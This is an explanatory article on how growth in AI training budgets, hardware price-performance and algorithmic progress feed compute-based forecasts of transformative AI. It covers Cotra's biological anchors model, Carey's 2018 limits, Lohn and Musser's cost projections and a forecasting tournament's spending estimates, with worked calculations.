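# Growth in AI training budgets and what it implies for AI timelines

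## How a spending forecast becomes a date

An AI model's training budget is the money its developer spends on the computation that produces it. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level of ability. Since 2020, forecasters have produced several influential timelines by estimating how much computation an advanced system would need, then working out the year in which some developer could pay for it.

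*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. It estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train. Forecasters usually try to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world would match that of the industrial revolution. Others try to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines as AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can do. Davidson assumes that AGI needs about ten times as much computation as transformative AI, so two forecasters who agree on every trend can still name different years if they are predicting different kinds of AI.

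### Why forecasters count computation

Present-day AI systems learn by trial and error. In voice recognition, an example from Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a program takes in a recording, guesses the words, compares its guess with the right answer, and adjusts its internal numbers, millions of times over. All of this is arithmetic, which forecasters count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A single multiplication is one FLOP. A training run is the computation that produces one finished model, excluding earlier experiments and all later use. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Training PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

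Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) makes the case for forecasting computation. A 2022 visual guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, gives her reasons. Researchers had proposed many of the successful designs of modern AI decades earlier, but these became competitive only once they could be run on far more computation. Scaling laws, the statistical regularities that link a model's performance to the size of its training run, suggest that the gains will continue predictably. Computation had also grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had improved only 44-fold since 2012.

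Forecasters also use computation partly because it can be counted in FLOP, while data and ideas have no standard unit. This makes computation easy to forecast, but doesn't make computation the true bottleneck, and Epoch AI questions whether it will still be one in a decade. The historical argument is stronger, although the 44-fold figure comes from image-recognition programs, and later estimates for frontier models are much higher.

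### From a budget to a year

Cotra separately estimates how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms and the year in which a developer could afford that much.

Fixing a base year is necessary because algorithms improve. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability; if a later method needs half the FLOP for the same result, each FLOP counts double. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since the base year. For a single training run Davidson writes it as a product:

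> effective compute = dollars × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

In a forecast, the dollars are developers' willingness to spend, meaning the most any of them would pay for one training run's computation in a given year. FLOP per dollar is price-performance, the computation a dollar of hardware provides. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and, according to Epoch AI, rents for about $2 an hour. If a training run achieves 35% of the peak speed, $1 buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and $1 billion buys about 6 × 10²⁶.

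The forecast date is the first year in which the product reaches the requirement. Karnofsky makes the same comparison in dollars. In 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Better hardware and software lower that cost, while a growing economy and AI's growing role in it raise the affordable amount to $1 trillion and beyond. The forecast date for transformative AI is when the cost falls to the affordable amount.

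To turn this into years, let the gap be the requirement divided by the effective compute of today's largest run. Suppose spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency multiply each year by s, p and a. Effective compute then multiplies by s × p × a in one year, and by that product to the power t in t years. Setting the result equal to the gap and taking logarithms gives the wait:

> years to wait = log(gap) ÷ (log s + log p + log a)

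Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If spending grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, price-performance by 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, effective compute grows by the product of the three, 10.5, and closes that gap in about 3.9 years. This growth rate is close to the 10.7 that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports from Epoch AI's data. If spending stops growing, the yearly factor drops to 4.2 and the wait lengthens to about 6.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the physical computation in frontier training runs is growing by a factor of 5 a year, compared with 3.5 in this example. At that pace, the wait would be 3.4 years.

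To put a price on the example, suppose today's largest run costs $1 billion. A run 10,000 times larger would cost $10 trillion at today's prices and with today's algorithms. After 3.9 years at the rates above, it would cost about $36 billion, because better algorithms would have cut the computation needed 74-fold and each dollar would buy 3.7 times as much computation. If spending stayed at $1 billion, the developer would have to wait another 2.5 years. A trillion-dollar run would be needed only if the gap were much wider, or if prices and algorithms improved much more slowly.

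Nobody knows well how wide the gap is. Davidson would not be surprised by one order of magnitude or by eight. The slower the growth, the wider the range of dates this uncertainty produces. At 10.5 times a year, closing the gap would take between one and nearly eight years, while with spending frozen it would take between 1.6 and almost 13.

The growth rates will also change. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, divide past growth of about one order of magnitude a year into 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from algorithms. Between 20% and full automation, the slides give 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, on the reasoning that budgets reach limits while AI speeds up research. The factors also aren't independent. In the first months of 2026, when chips were scarce, the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%, according to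 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so part of any extra spending went on higher prices.

Anyone checking a published example needs to know which kind of growth rate it uses. In one example, Davidson adds rates of 30%, 40% and 40% to get 110%, and calculates that growth of six orders of magnitude would take 13 years. These are instantaneous rates, like continuously compounded interest, so 110% means growth by a factor of 3 a year. If they are read as ordinary yearly rates, the combined factor is only about 2.5 (1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4), and the wait is nearly 15 years.

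### Where the dollars come from

Willingness to spend has parts of its own:

> dollars for one run = size of the economy × share spent on AI × share of AI spending that goes to one run

World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a $1 billion training run costs one part in 100,000 of it. An economy growing 3% a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold. A training budget that grows tenfold in a few years therefore takes up a growing share of the economy, which can't continue indefinitely. Cotra capped the budget for one run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, citing past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) put that ceiling at $233 billion, based on US GDP in 2021. A budget that started at $1 billion and grew 2.5 times a year would reach the ceiling in about six years. After that, it could grow only as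 fast as the economy, though AI itself might speed up economic growth.

A trillion-dollar training run would cost 1% of world output. If that run were a tenth of all AI spending, total AI spending would be 10% of world output.

If nothing limits spending, the time a training budget takes to grow from $1 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 1,000, depends only on its growth rate.

| Growth of the budget | As a yearly factor | OOMs a year | Years from $1 billion to $1 trillion |
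|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 1.41 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 0.2 OOMs a year | 1.58 | 0.20 | 15 |
| 2.5 times a year | 2.50 | 0.40 | 7.5 |

Forecasters and researchers have proposed all three rates. Cotra assumed the two-year doubling after 2025. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated 0.2 OOMs a year from 25 large systems, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.4. That interval alone allows anything from 7.5 to 30 years. The fastest rate is close to the one Cottier and colleagues measured in 2024.

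A tenfold error in the starting sum also moves the date, by 2.5 years at the fastest of these rates and by more than six years at the slowest. Errors that large are easy to make because people use "AI spending" for sums that differ by far more than a factor of ten.

### Five sums that pass for AI spending

The smallest figure is the amortised cost of one training run, which is the share of the hardware's price charged to that run based on how much of the hardware's life it uses. Under the simplest method, which Epoch AI set out in 2023, a three-month run on chips that the developer replaces after two years is charged one-eighth of their price. Cottier and colleagues instead charge the run for the value the chips lose during it. They estimate that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear, so the same three-month run would be charged only about 8%. Their $40 million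 estimate for GPT-4 uses this method and adds the cost of electricity. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, partly because the rent includes the cloud company's profit.

Cluster cost is the full up-front price of the chips, buildings and power supply on which a developer trains a model. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware for GPT-4 alone at $800 million, twenty times the amortised figure. The two sums have grown at nearly the same rate, 2.5 and 2.4 times a year, so a forecaster can use either to estimate a growth rate. The choice matters for predicting when spending will reach a given level, because spending takes more than three years to grow twentyfold at 2.5 times a year, and almost nine if it doubles every two years. The ratio also depends on the length of the training run, since a longer run uses up more of the hardware's life.

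A lab's yearly compute bill covers everything it runs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, the computation a lab uses for experiments and training, and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Cottier and colleagues had estimated that all the computation behind a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, but their estimate covers the development of a single model, while OpenAI's bill includes research across the whole company.

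Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's yearly spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. OpenAI owned hardly any such assets in 2024 and rented its computing power from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft. When Microsoft buys chips, it records their price as capex at once, and OpenAI then pays rent for the same chips over several years. Adding Microsoft's capex to OpenAI's bill would therefore count the chips twice. Much of a large technology company's capex also has little to do with frontier models. Google says that about half its machine learning computing power goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

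The largest sum is the whole industry's capital expenditure. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected it to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The five frontier developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

"Trillion-dollar" can refer to any of these, and the scale of what it describes varies accordingly.

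| Sum that reaches $1 trillion | What that would amount to |
|---|---|
| Amortised cost of one run | 25,000 times GPT-4's; at GPT-4's ratio, the hardware would cost $20 trillion |
| Cluster cost | 1,250 times the price of GPT-4's hardware; at the same ratio, a run with an amortised cost of $50 billion |
| One lab's yearly compute bill | 20 times the $50 billion OpenAI planned for 2026; at its 2024 proportions, about $70 billion for all the year's final runs |
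| One company's yearly capex | One firm spending as much as the whole industry in 2026 |
| The industry's yearly capex | Roughly the level of 2026 |

### What money does not settle

A developer that can afford a training run may choose not to do it. OpenAI raised training computation about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which Epoch AI describes as an exception to the trend. GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025.

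Developers also need time to turn money into a working model. The affordability formula has no term for this lead time, which runs from planning a new AI model to deploying it and includes building any data centre, power plant or chip factory it needs. The formula has no term for training data either. Karnofsky points to a harder obstacle: developers must hire researchers, run experiments and, above all, find a way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. This is simple enough for labelling photographs but could prove prohibitively difficult for scientific research, where one try may last months, however much computation the developer can buy.

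The calculated date can also be too late, because it is based on training a single very large model by known methods, and transformative AI might come by a cheaper route. Karnofsky thinks it possible that companies will build many specialised systems for different parts of the economy and eventually combine them, without ever doing an extremely expensive training run. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because of obstacles such as regulation, and to understate it in the long term, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

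## 2018 to 2020: the first model of what developers would pay

Forecasters began to treat the training budget as a limit in 2018, after OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the computation behind the best-known AI results since 2012. It found that the largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months, growing about tenfold a year. Between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind released in 2017, the computation in the largest run rose more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every two years, it would have risen sevenfold. OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, so commentators of the time use that number, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes it.

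When a paper described its program in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by the days of training, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. The two methods agreed to within 10% for AlexNet. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size hardly matter over a 300,000-fold range. The choice of systems matters more, because a few exceptional projects at the end of a short series can make the whole trend steeper. A wider set of systems with three more years of data gives a doubling time of 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021.

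### Where the money would run out

Cheaper chips explained only a small part of this growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It thought this could continue for several more years. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and companies already owned far larger fleets of inference chips that they could switch to training. The world also spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, which OpenAI took as a sign that absolute limits were far away.

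Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018), by Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how long spending on training runs could keep growing. The estimate required three numbers: the cost of the largest current run, the rate at which that cost was growing, and the most that anyone could pay. Carey put the cost of the largest run at roughly $10 million, based on AlphaGo Zero and including trial runs. He calculated the growth rate from the increase in computation and the fall in its price. The price had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run, but only every twelve years more recently, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

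Carey's third number was the most that a developer would spend on a single training run, which depended on the developer. The US government might spend 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, and the trend would reach that sum in five to six years. Amazon and Google each had a yearly research budget of around $20 billion, and a company that spent its whole budget on one run could keep up with the trend for only 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

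Carey's formula mistakenly treats 0.97, the number of years a tenfold increase takes, as the number of tenfold increases in a year. With this corrected, the government's limit arrives after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The starting cost is a larger source of error, because OpenAI thought the amortised cost of the biggest runs was much lower than the millions their hardware cost to buy. If AlphaGo Zero cost $1 million, each of Carey's limits arrives more than a year later.

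Growth fell below the trend long before reaching any of these limits. By Carey's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At tenfold growth a year, the largest run in 2022 would have used more than ten thousand times as much compute, but PaLM, which Google trained that year, used only about 16 times as much. The gap in dollars was just as wide. By Carey's arithmetic, the trend would have reached a $20 billion run by early 2023 at the latest, while GPT-4, released that March, cost about $40 million on the amortised estimate. Carey had called his figures upper bounds and warned that growth might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected. Developers fell behind the trend while they could still afford to keep up with it, so a forecast of budgets needs an assumption about what developers will choose to spend as well as a ceiling.

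### What faster growth implied for the date

OpenAI presented its trend as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, used it to argue that AGI might be near. Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the trend suggested the opposite. Everyone could already see how much AI had improved. If that improvement had taken far more computation than people realised, then each unit of computation had achieved less than they thought and the growth was less sustainable, so progress should soon slow, at a disappointing level. People usually interpret such figures this way in other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but discover new drugs at a steady rate, nobody takes the spending as a sign that a breakthrough is close.

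*On AI and Compute* (2019) replied that the argument assumes we can measure AI's capability accurately. If we can't, learning that more computation went into existing systems might mean that they were better than they looked. The reply also changes the question from how much each extra unit of computation improves a system to how much computation a human-level system needs in total. If that total is fixed, faster growth in computation does bring human-level AI closer.

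Garfinkel had described this way around the problem in a footnote. A forecaster would have to estimate how much computation it takes to match a human brain, show that developers could obtain that much before growth hit its limits, and argue that it would be nearly enough to build a system that can do much of what people do. He doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly.

Carey had already tried the first two. Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain for one second varied enormously, but their median implied that simulating an eighteen-year childhood would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He also considered a learner as slow as AlphaGo Zero, which played 2.5 million games before it outperformed the best human players. A person would need nearly 300 years to play that many games at an hour each, and simulating a brain for that long would take about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Carey guessed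 that AGI might come either before or after this second milestone.

### Cotra's spending model

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took on all three steps in 2020. She defined transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that she used the date when someone could afford to train such a system as a proxy for the date when transformative AI would arrive.

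In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) started her estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI from the human brain, which she took to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She multiplied this by ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. How much training such a model needs depends mainly on how long it must act before it can learn whether it acted well, which Cotra thought could be anything from a second to several years. The median requirement therefore ranges from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Three other comparisons, with evolution, the genome and a human lifetime, widen the full range to about 22 orders of magnitude.

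The model assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and that this spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country, whose economy grows 3% a year. It also assumes that one dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is then the probability that training it requires no more computation than the budget can buy, after allowing for better algorithms.

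In the model, spending doubles every two years, while the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Some accounts mistakenly apply the 2.5-year figure to spending, which makes spending reach its ceiling almost five years too late.

The spreadsheet people usually link to is a template, with a placeholder weight of 17% for each of the six biological hypotheses that readers can change. Cotra published her best guess separately, along with a conservative and an aggressive version. She put most weight on the three hypotheses that compare the brain with present-day neural networks.

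The spending side is simple enough to work through by hand. US output was about $21 trillion in 2020, and 3% growth takes it to about $24 trillion in 2025, which puts the ceiling that year at $240 billion. The ceiling also rises by 3% a year, so the budget catches it when

> $1 billion × 2^(t/2) = $240 billion × 1.03^t

where t is the number of years since the start of 2025. Taking logarithms gives t = 17.3, or 2042. By then the budget has reached $400 billion and a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the largest run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

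| Year | Budget for the largest run | Share of US GDP | FLOP per dollar | Size of the run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 0.004% | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 0.02% | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 0.1% | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 0.5% | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2042 | $400 billion | 1% | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | $503 billion | 1% | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² |
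| 2073 | $1 trillion | 1% | 2.6 × 10²³ | 3 × 10³⁵ |

After 2042, only economic growth raises the budget. If US GDP grows 3% a year, it reaches $100 trillion in 2073, and the budget reaches $1 trillion. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, when the budget is only half a trillion dollars, so her central forecast doesn't depend on a trillion-dollar run.

The computation used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 1.87 a year until spending reaches its ceiling in 2042. After that it grows by a factor of 1.36 a year, almost entirely because hardware gets cheaper. These figures exclude better algorithms, which Cotra assumed would halve the computation required about every 2.5 years. Later evidence suggests that this was too slow. At the pace she assumed, the largest run in 2042 would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to the middle of her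 range for neural networks.

Carey's milestones show how much the dates depend on the requirement. On Cotra's budget, developers could afford his eighteen-year simulation in 2025 and his 300-year one in 2030. Her dates are decades later because she thought a developer would also have to pay for a long search for the right program. She told Filan that earlier forecasters who compared computers with brains had underestimated the cost of finding that program once a powerful enough computer existed.

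### Why 1% of one country's output

Without a limit, the budget for a single training run would exceed the size of the US economy by 2057. Cotra based the limit on what rich countries had spent on technology they considered urgent. The usual examples of such spending are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

She considered tying the limit to world output instead, since large technology companies earn money worldwide. But she expected coordinating across the world to be harder than within one country, so she would have used a smaller percentage. National GDP also offered more precedents to compare with. She was unsure about the choice.

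Those precedents support a figure somewhat below 1%. Carey used the same two projects in 2018. According to his notes, the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion over three years, nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945. That compares three years of spending with one year of GDP, so the share in any single year was smaller. NASA's spending peaked in 1966 at $4.5 billion, or 0.55% of that year's $815 billion GDP. Astral Codex Ten puts the Manhattan Project at about 0.5% of GDP at its height. Cotra's ceiling for a single training run is therefore about twice the share of GDP that either entire project took in its most expensive year.

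The comparison is even more generous because the megaproject figures include laboratories, failed designs, factories and staff, while a training budget excludes even the earlier experiments. If final runs used a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a developer with a $400 billion run in 2042 would spend $4 trillion on R&D compute in total, a tenth of US GDP. A developer near its spending limit could put a larger share into a single run, but it would still need experiments to work out what to run.

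### Whether a company can spend like a state

The US government could raise 1% of GDP through taxes or borrowing. A company has to earn the money or persuade investors to provide it, and in 2018 Carey put the private limit at $20 billion, a tenth of the government's. The budget on Cotra's path passes $20 billion in 2033.

Cotra agreed that a projection for a single firm would be worth making and sketched how to do it. A forecaster would estimate how much extra output a transformative model would generate worldwide, how much of that the developer could keep as profit, and how large the leading developer would be by then. From those estimates, the forecaster could work out how much a rational firm should be willing to invest. Cotra expected real firms to spend less than that because they might not be able to raise the capital, even for an unprecedentedly profitable project. One of her readers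 thought they might spend more if a rich owner or a company with money to spare funded the research without expecting a return on schedule.

Later spending has weakened Carey's estimate of the private limit. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, more than twice what he thought the largest technology companies could manage. The industry's capital expenditure that year, approaching $1 trillion, was about 3% of US GDP, a larger share than either megaproject took at its peak. Private investors have funded AI on the scale of a state, but most of that money goes to data centres that serve customers and to research spread over many models, so it doesn't show that a company would put 1% of GDP into one training run.

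A government could also take over private companies' AI chips, which a company cannot do. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US project that did this, and spent a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan or Apollo projects at their peak, could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, assuming ample money and political support. On Cotra's path, a single developer reaches that scale in 2035. Much of the gain comes from pooling chips that competing companies would otherwise use separately. Cotra's model does not represent this pooling because it has only one budget for one developer.

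### Whether $1 billion by 2025 was too high

Cotra got her starting figure by extending the trend in the cost of the largest runs to 2025. Astral Codex Ten said the result was "starting to sound kind of absurd", since investors had founded all of OpenAI with $1 billion. Her figure was still far below what OpenAI's trend implied, which on Carey's numbers was a billion-dollar run by about 2020. She assumed even slower growth after 2025, with spending doubling every two years. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* later compared some of her inputs, including spending, with forecasts from a forecasting tournament.

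She seems to have overshot, though by less than the sceptics feared. Her $1 billion is best compared with the amortised cost of a run, because it covers computation priced per FLOP, not the purchase of a data centre. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in early 2023, growth at the measured rate of 2.4 times a year would have taken the largest run to around $230 million two years later. All of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 together cost about $500 million, which is consistent with a largest run of a few hundred million. Her figure was therefore about four times too high, or about two times too high at rental prices, which are roughly double the amortised cost. Compared with the cost of buying a cluster, her figure would look too low, since the hardware for GPT-4 alone cost $800 million.

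Cotra's starting point was too high and her growth rate too low. A fourfold overestimate of initial spending amounts to four years of growth if spending doubles every two years, but much less if spending keeps growing at the measured rate. A budget of $250 million in 2025 that grows by a factor of 2.4 each year overtakes her projection before 2028.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps her values for the others. The last column gives the year in which the largest run reaches 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

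| Assumption | Ceiling reached | Budget at that point | Budget reaches $1 trillion | Run reaches 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 2042 | $400 billion | 2073 | 2042 |
| Spending doubles every 2.5 years | 2047 | $460 billion | 2073 | 2044 |
| $250 million in 2025 | 2046 | $455 billion | 2073 | 2044 |
| Ceiling of 0.5% of US GDP | 2040 | $190 billion | 2096 | 2044 |
| Ceiling of 1% of world output | 2046 | $1.9 trillion | 2044 | 2042 |
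| Fixed ceiling of $20 billion | 2033 | $20 billion | Never | 2053 |

The date of a trillion-dollar budget depends almost entirely on the ceiling. Basing the ceiling on world output, about $100 trillion, instead of United States output moves that date from 2073 to 2044. The date when a developer could afford the computation hardly changes between most of these cases, because falling prices soon make up for a smaller budget. A company that could never spend more than $20 billion gets there only eleven years later than one that could spend twenty times as much. Someone who thinks Cotra's ceiling is unrealistic therefore has good reason to reject her path to a trillion dollars, but much less reason to reject her dates for transformative AI.

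### From 2050 to 2040

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that Cotra's best-guess version of the model gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. She usually rounded the median to 2050. Karnofsky found the forecast more informative than any other on the subject, but saw its many uncertain assumptions as a weakness.

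In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 35%. One reason was that she now expected early commercial systems to attract more investment and speed up research on chips and algorithms. The 2020 model had fixed the growth of budgets in advance, regardless of how valuable AI turned out to be.

Most of her other reasons lowered her estimate of the computation needed. She had come to think that an AI would be transformative if it could automate AI research, a lower bar than the one she had pictured in 2020. She also found it more plausible that developers could train a transformative model mostly on short tasks, which in her model can cut that computation by several orders of magnitude. Deep learning had kept improving without running into an obvious barrier.

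Another correction was to the price of computation. She had based her 2020 figure on the public rental rate for an ageing chip. Newer chips, discounts for large buyers and more efficient use of the hardware meant that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. A tenfold gain brings a date in the 2040s forward by three or four years at most, so this correction can't account for the whole ten-year shift.

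Faster growth in spending can account for even less of it while the 1% ceiling stands. On the original path, developers already spend $181 billion on the largest run in 2040, when the ceiling is $374 billion. Faster growth could therefore only about double that year's budget, which is worth little more than a year of progress at her rates for hardware and algorithms. It could make a much larger difference in 2030, when the ceiling is $278 billion, almost fifty times the $5.7 billion on her path. Spending the full $278 billion that year would buy a run as large as the one her path reaches in 2036.

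## 2022 and 2023: forecasts that spending growth would slow

In Cotra's model, the budget for the largest training run grows at a steady pace until 2042. Several forecasters in 2022 and 2023 thought that limited funding would slow AI development well before then. They used different methods but also drew on one another's work.

### When one training run would cost more than US GDP

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated what a developer would have to pay to keep up with the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI had published in 2018. Their paper, *AI and Compute*, has the same title as OpenAI's.

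They measured computation in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Renting enough of Google's TPU v3 chips in the cloud to do that much work cost about $450. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or $1.65 million worth of computation. The trend line was at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when GPT-3 came out and just over a million by the end of 2021, when a model on the trend would have cost more than $450 million.

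US GDP was about 50,000 times that sum, a gap of nearly 16 doublings once GDP growth is included. At 3.4 months per doubling, the cost of one training run would pass US GDP after about four and a half years, in June 2026. It would pass the cost of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and that of a year of the Apollo programme in October 2024. The Apollo date assumes that the programme cost 2.2% of GDP a year, four times the peak share that Carey had found. Using Carey's figure would make that date about seven months earlier.

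This calculation holds the price of computation constant. Lohn and Musser had some reason to assume this, because cloud prices had hardly changed for several years and Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip offered only 5% more full-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. But developers train large models with less precise arithmetic, at which the newest chips were two to three times faster. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an Epoch AI estimate that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.39 a year, and so doubles about every two years.

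Falling chip prices barely change the result, because training compute that doubles every 3.4 months doubles 3.5 times a year, and prices that halve every two years offset only half a doubling a year. Lohn and Musser also assumed that chips run at their full advertised speed, but developers achieve about 30% to 50% of it at best. Correcting this makes each run two to three times as expensive and brings the date forward by three to six months, which cancels much of the delay from cheaper chips.

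The growth rate matters far more. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) reports that the computation used for the largest models doubles about every seven months and its cost about every ten. The first three dates below are Lohn and Musser's, and the others use their method with the slower rates.

| Assumption | Cost doubles every | Cost passes US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computation doubles every 3.4 months, constant prices | 3.4 months | June 2026 |
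| Same, with FLOP per dollar doubling every four years | 3.7 months | November 2026 |
| Same, with FLOP per dollar doubling every two years | 4 months | May 2027 |
| Computation doubles every 7 months from the end of 2021, constant prices | 7 months | 2031 |
| Cost doubles every 10 months, from $450 million at the end of 2021 | 10 months | 2035 |
| Cost doubles every 10 months, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 | 10 months | 2039 |

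Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years. They thought it might have broken already, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computation that the trend predicted. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI later objected that their figure of $450 million was far too high for 2021, and was 70% confident that no training run that year had cost a tenth as much. His objection is partly misplaced, because $450 million was what a run would have cost if the trend had continued. If developers were spending less than a tenth of that, Lohn and Musser were right to suspect that the trend had already broken.

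They also expected chips to run out before money did. Under a generous estimate that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, a model on the trend at the end of 2025 would have needed all of those chips for three years. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year. Networking was another obstacle, because each copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model from Nvidia and Microsoft, was so large that it took up 280 chips, which had to keep passing results to one another.

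They argued that better algorithms would not make up the difference. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell only 25-fold, far too little to replace the growth in computing power in OpenAI's trend. They therefore advised governments to spend money on training and attracting researchers, not only on computing power.

That advice depends on how far growth would fall, and Lohn and Musser give no figure for that. If growth slowed from more than elevenfold a year to the factor of 2.4 that Epoch AI later measured, budgets would still rise almost sixfold every two years. Lohn and Musser's own estimate for GPT-4 shows that spending still had room to grow. They calculated that training a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. They suggested that GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had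 turned to adapting GPT-3 for products, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 that same year with about half the computation they had estimated.

### The tournament's $35 million

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. One question was how much would be spent on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters answered, and their median forecast for 2024 was $35 million.

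*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* fed the answers into Cotra's model. The model needs a doubling time, which the tournament had not asked for, so the analysts took the medians for 2024 and 2050 and assumed constant growth between them:

> doubling time = 26 years × log 2 ÷ log(2050 forecast ÷ 2024 forecast)

This gave a doubling time of 8.4 years, or growth of about 9% a year. Spending would therefore double about 3.1 times in 26 years, so the median forecast for 2050 must have been around $300 million.

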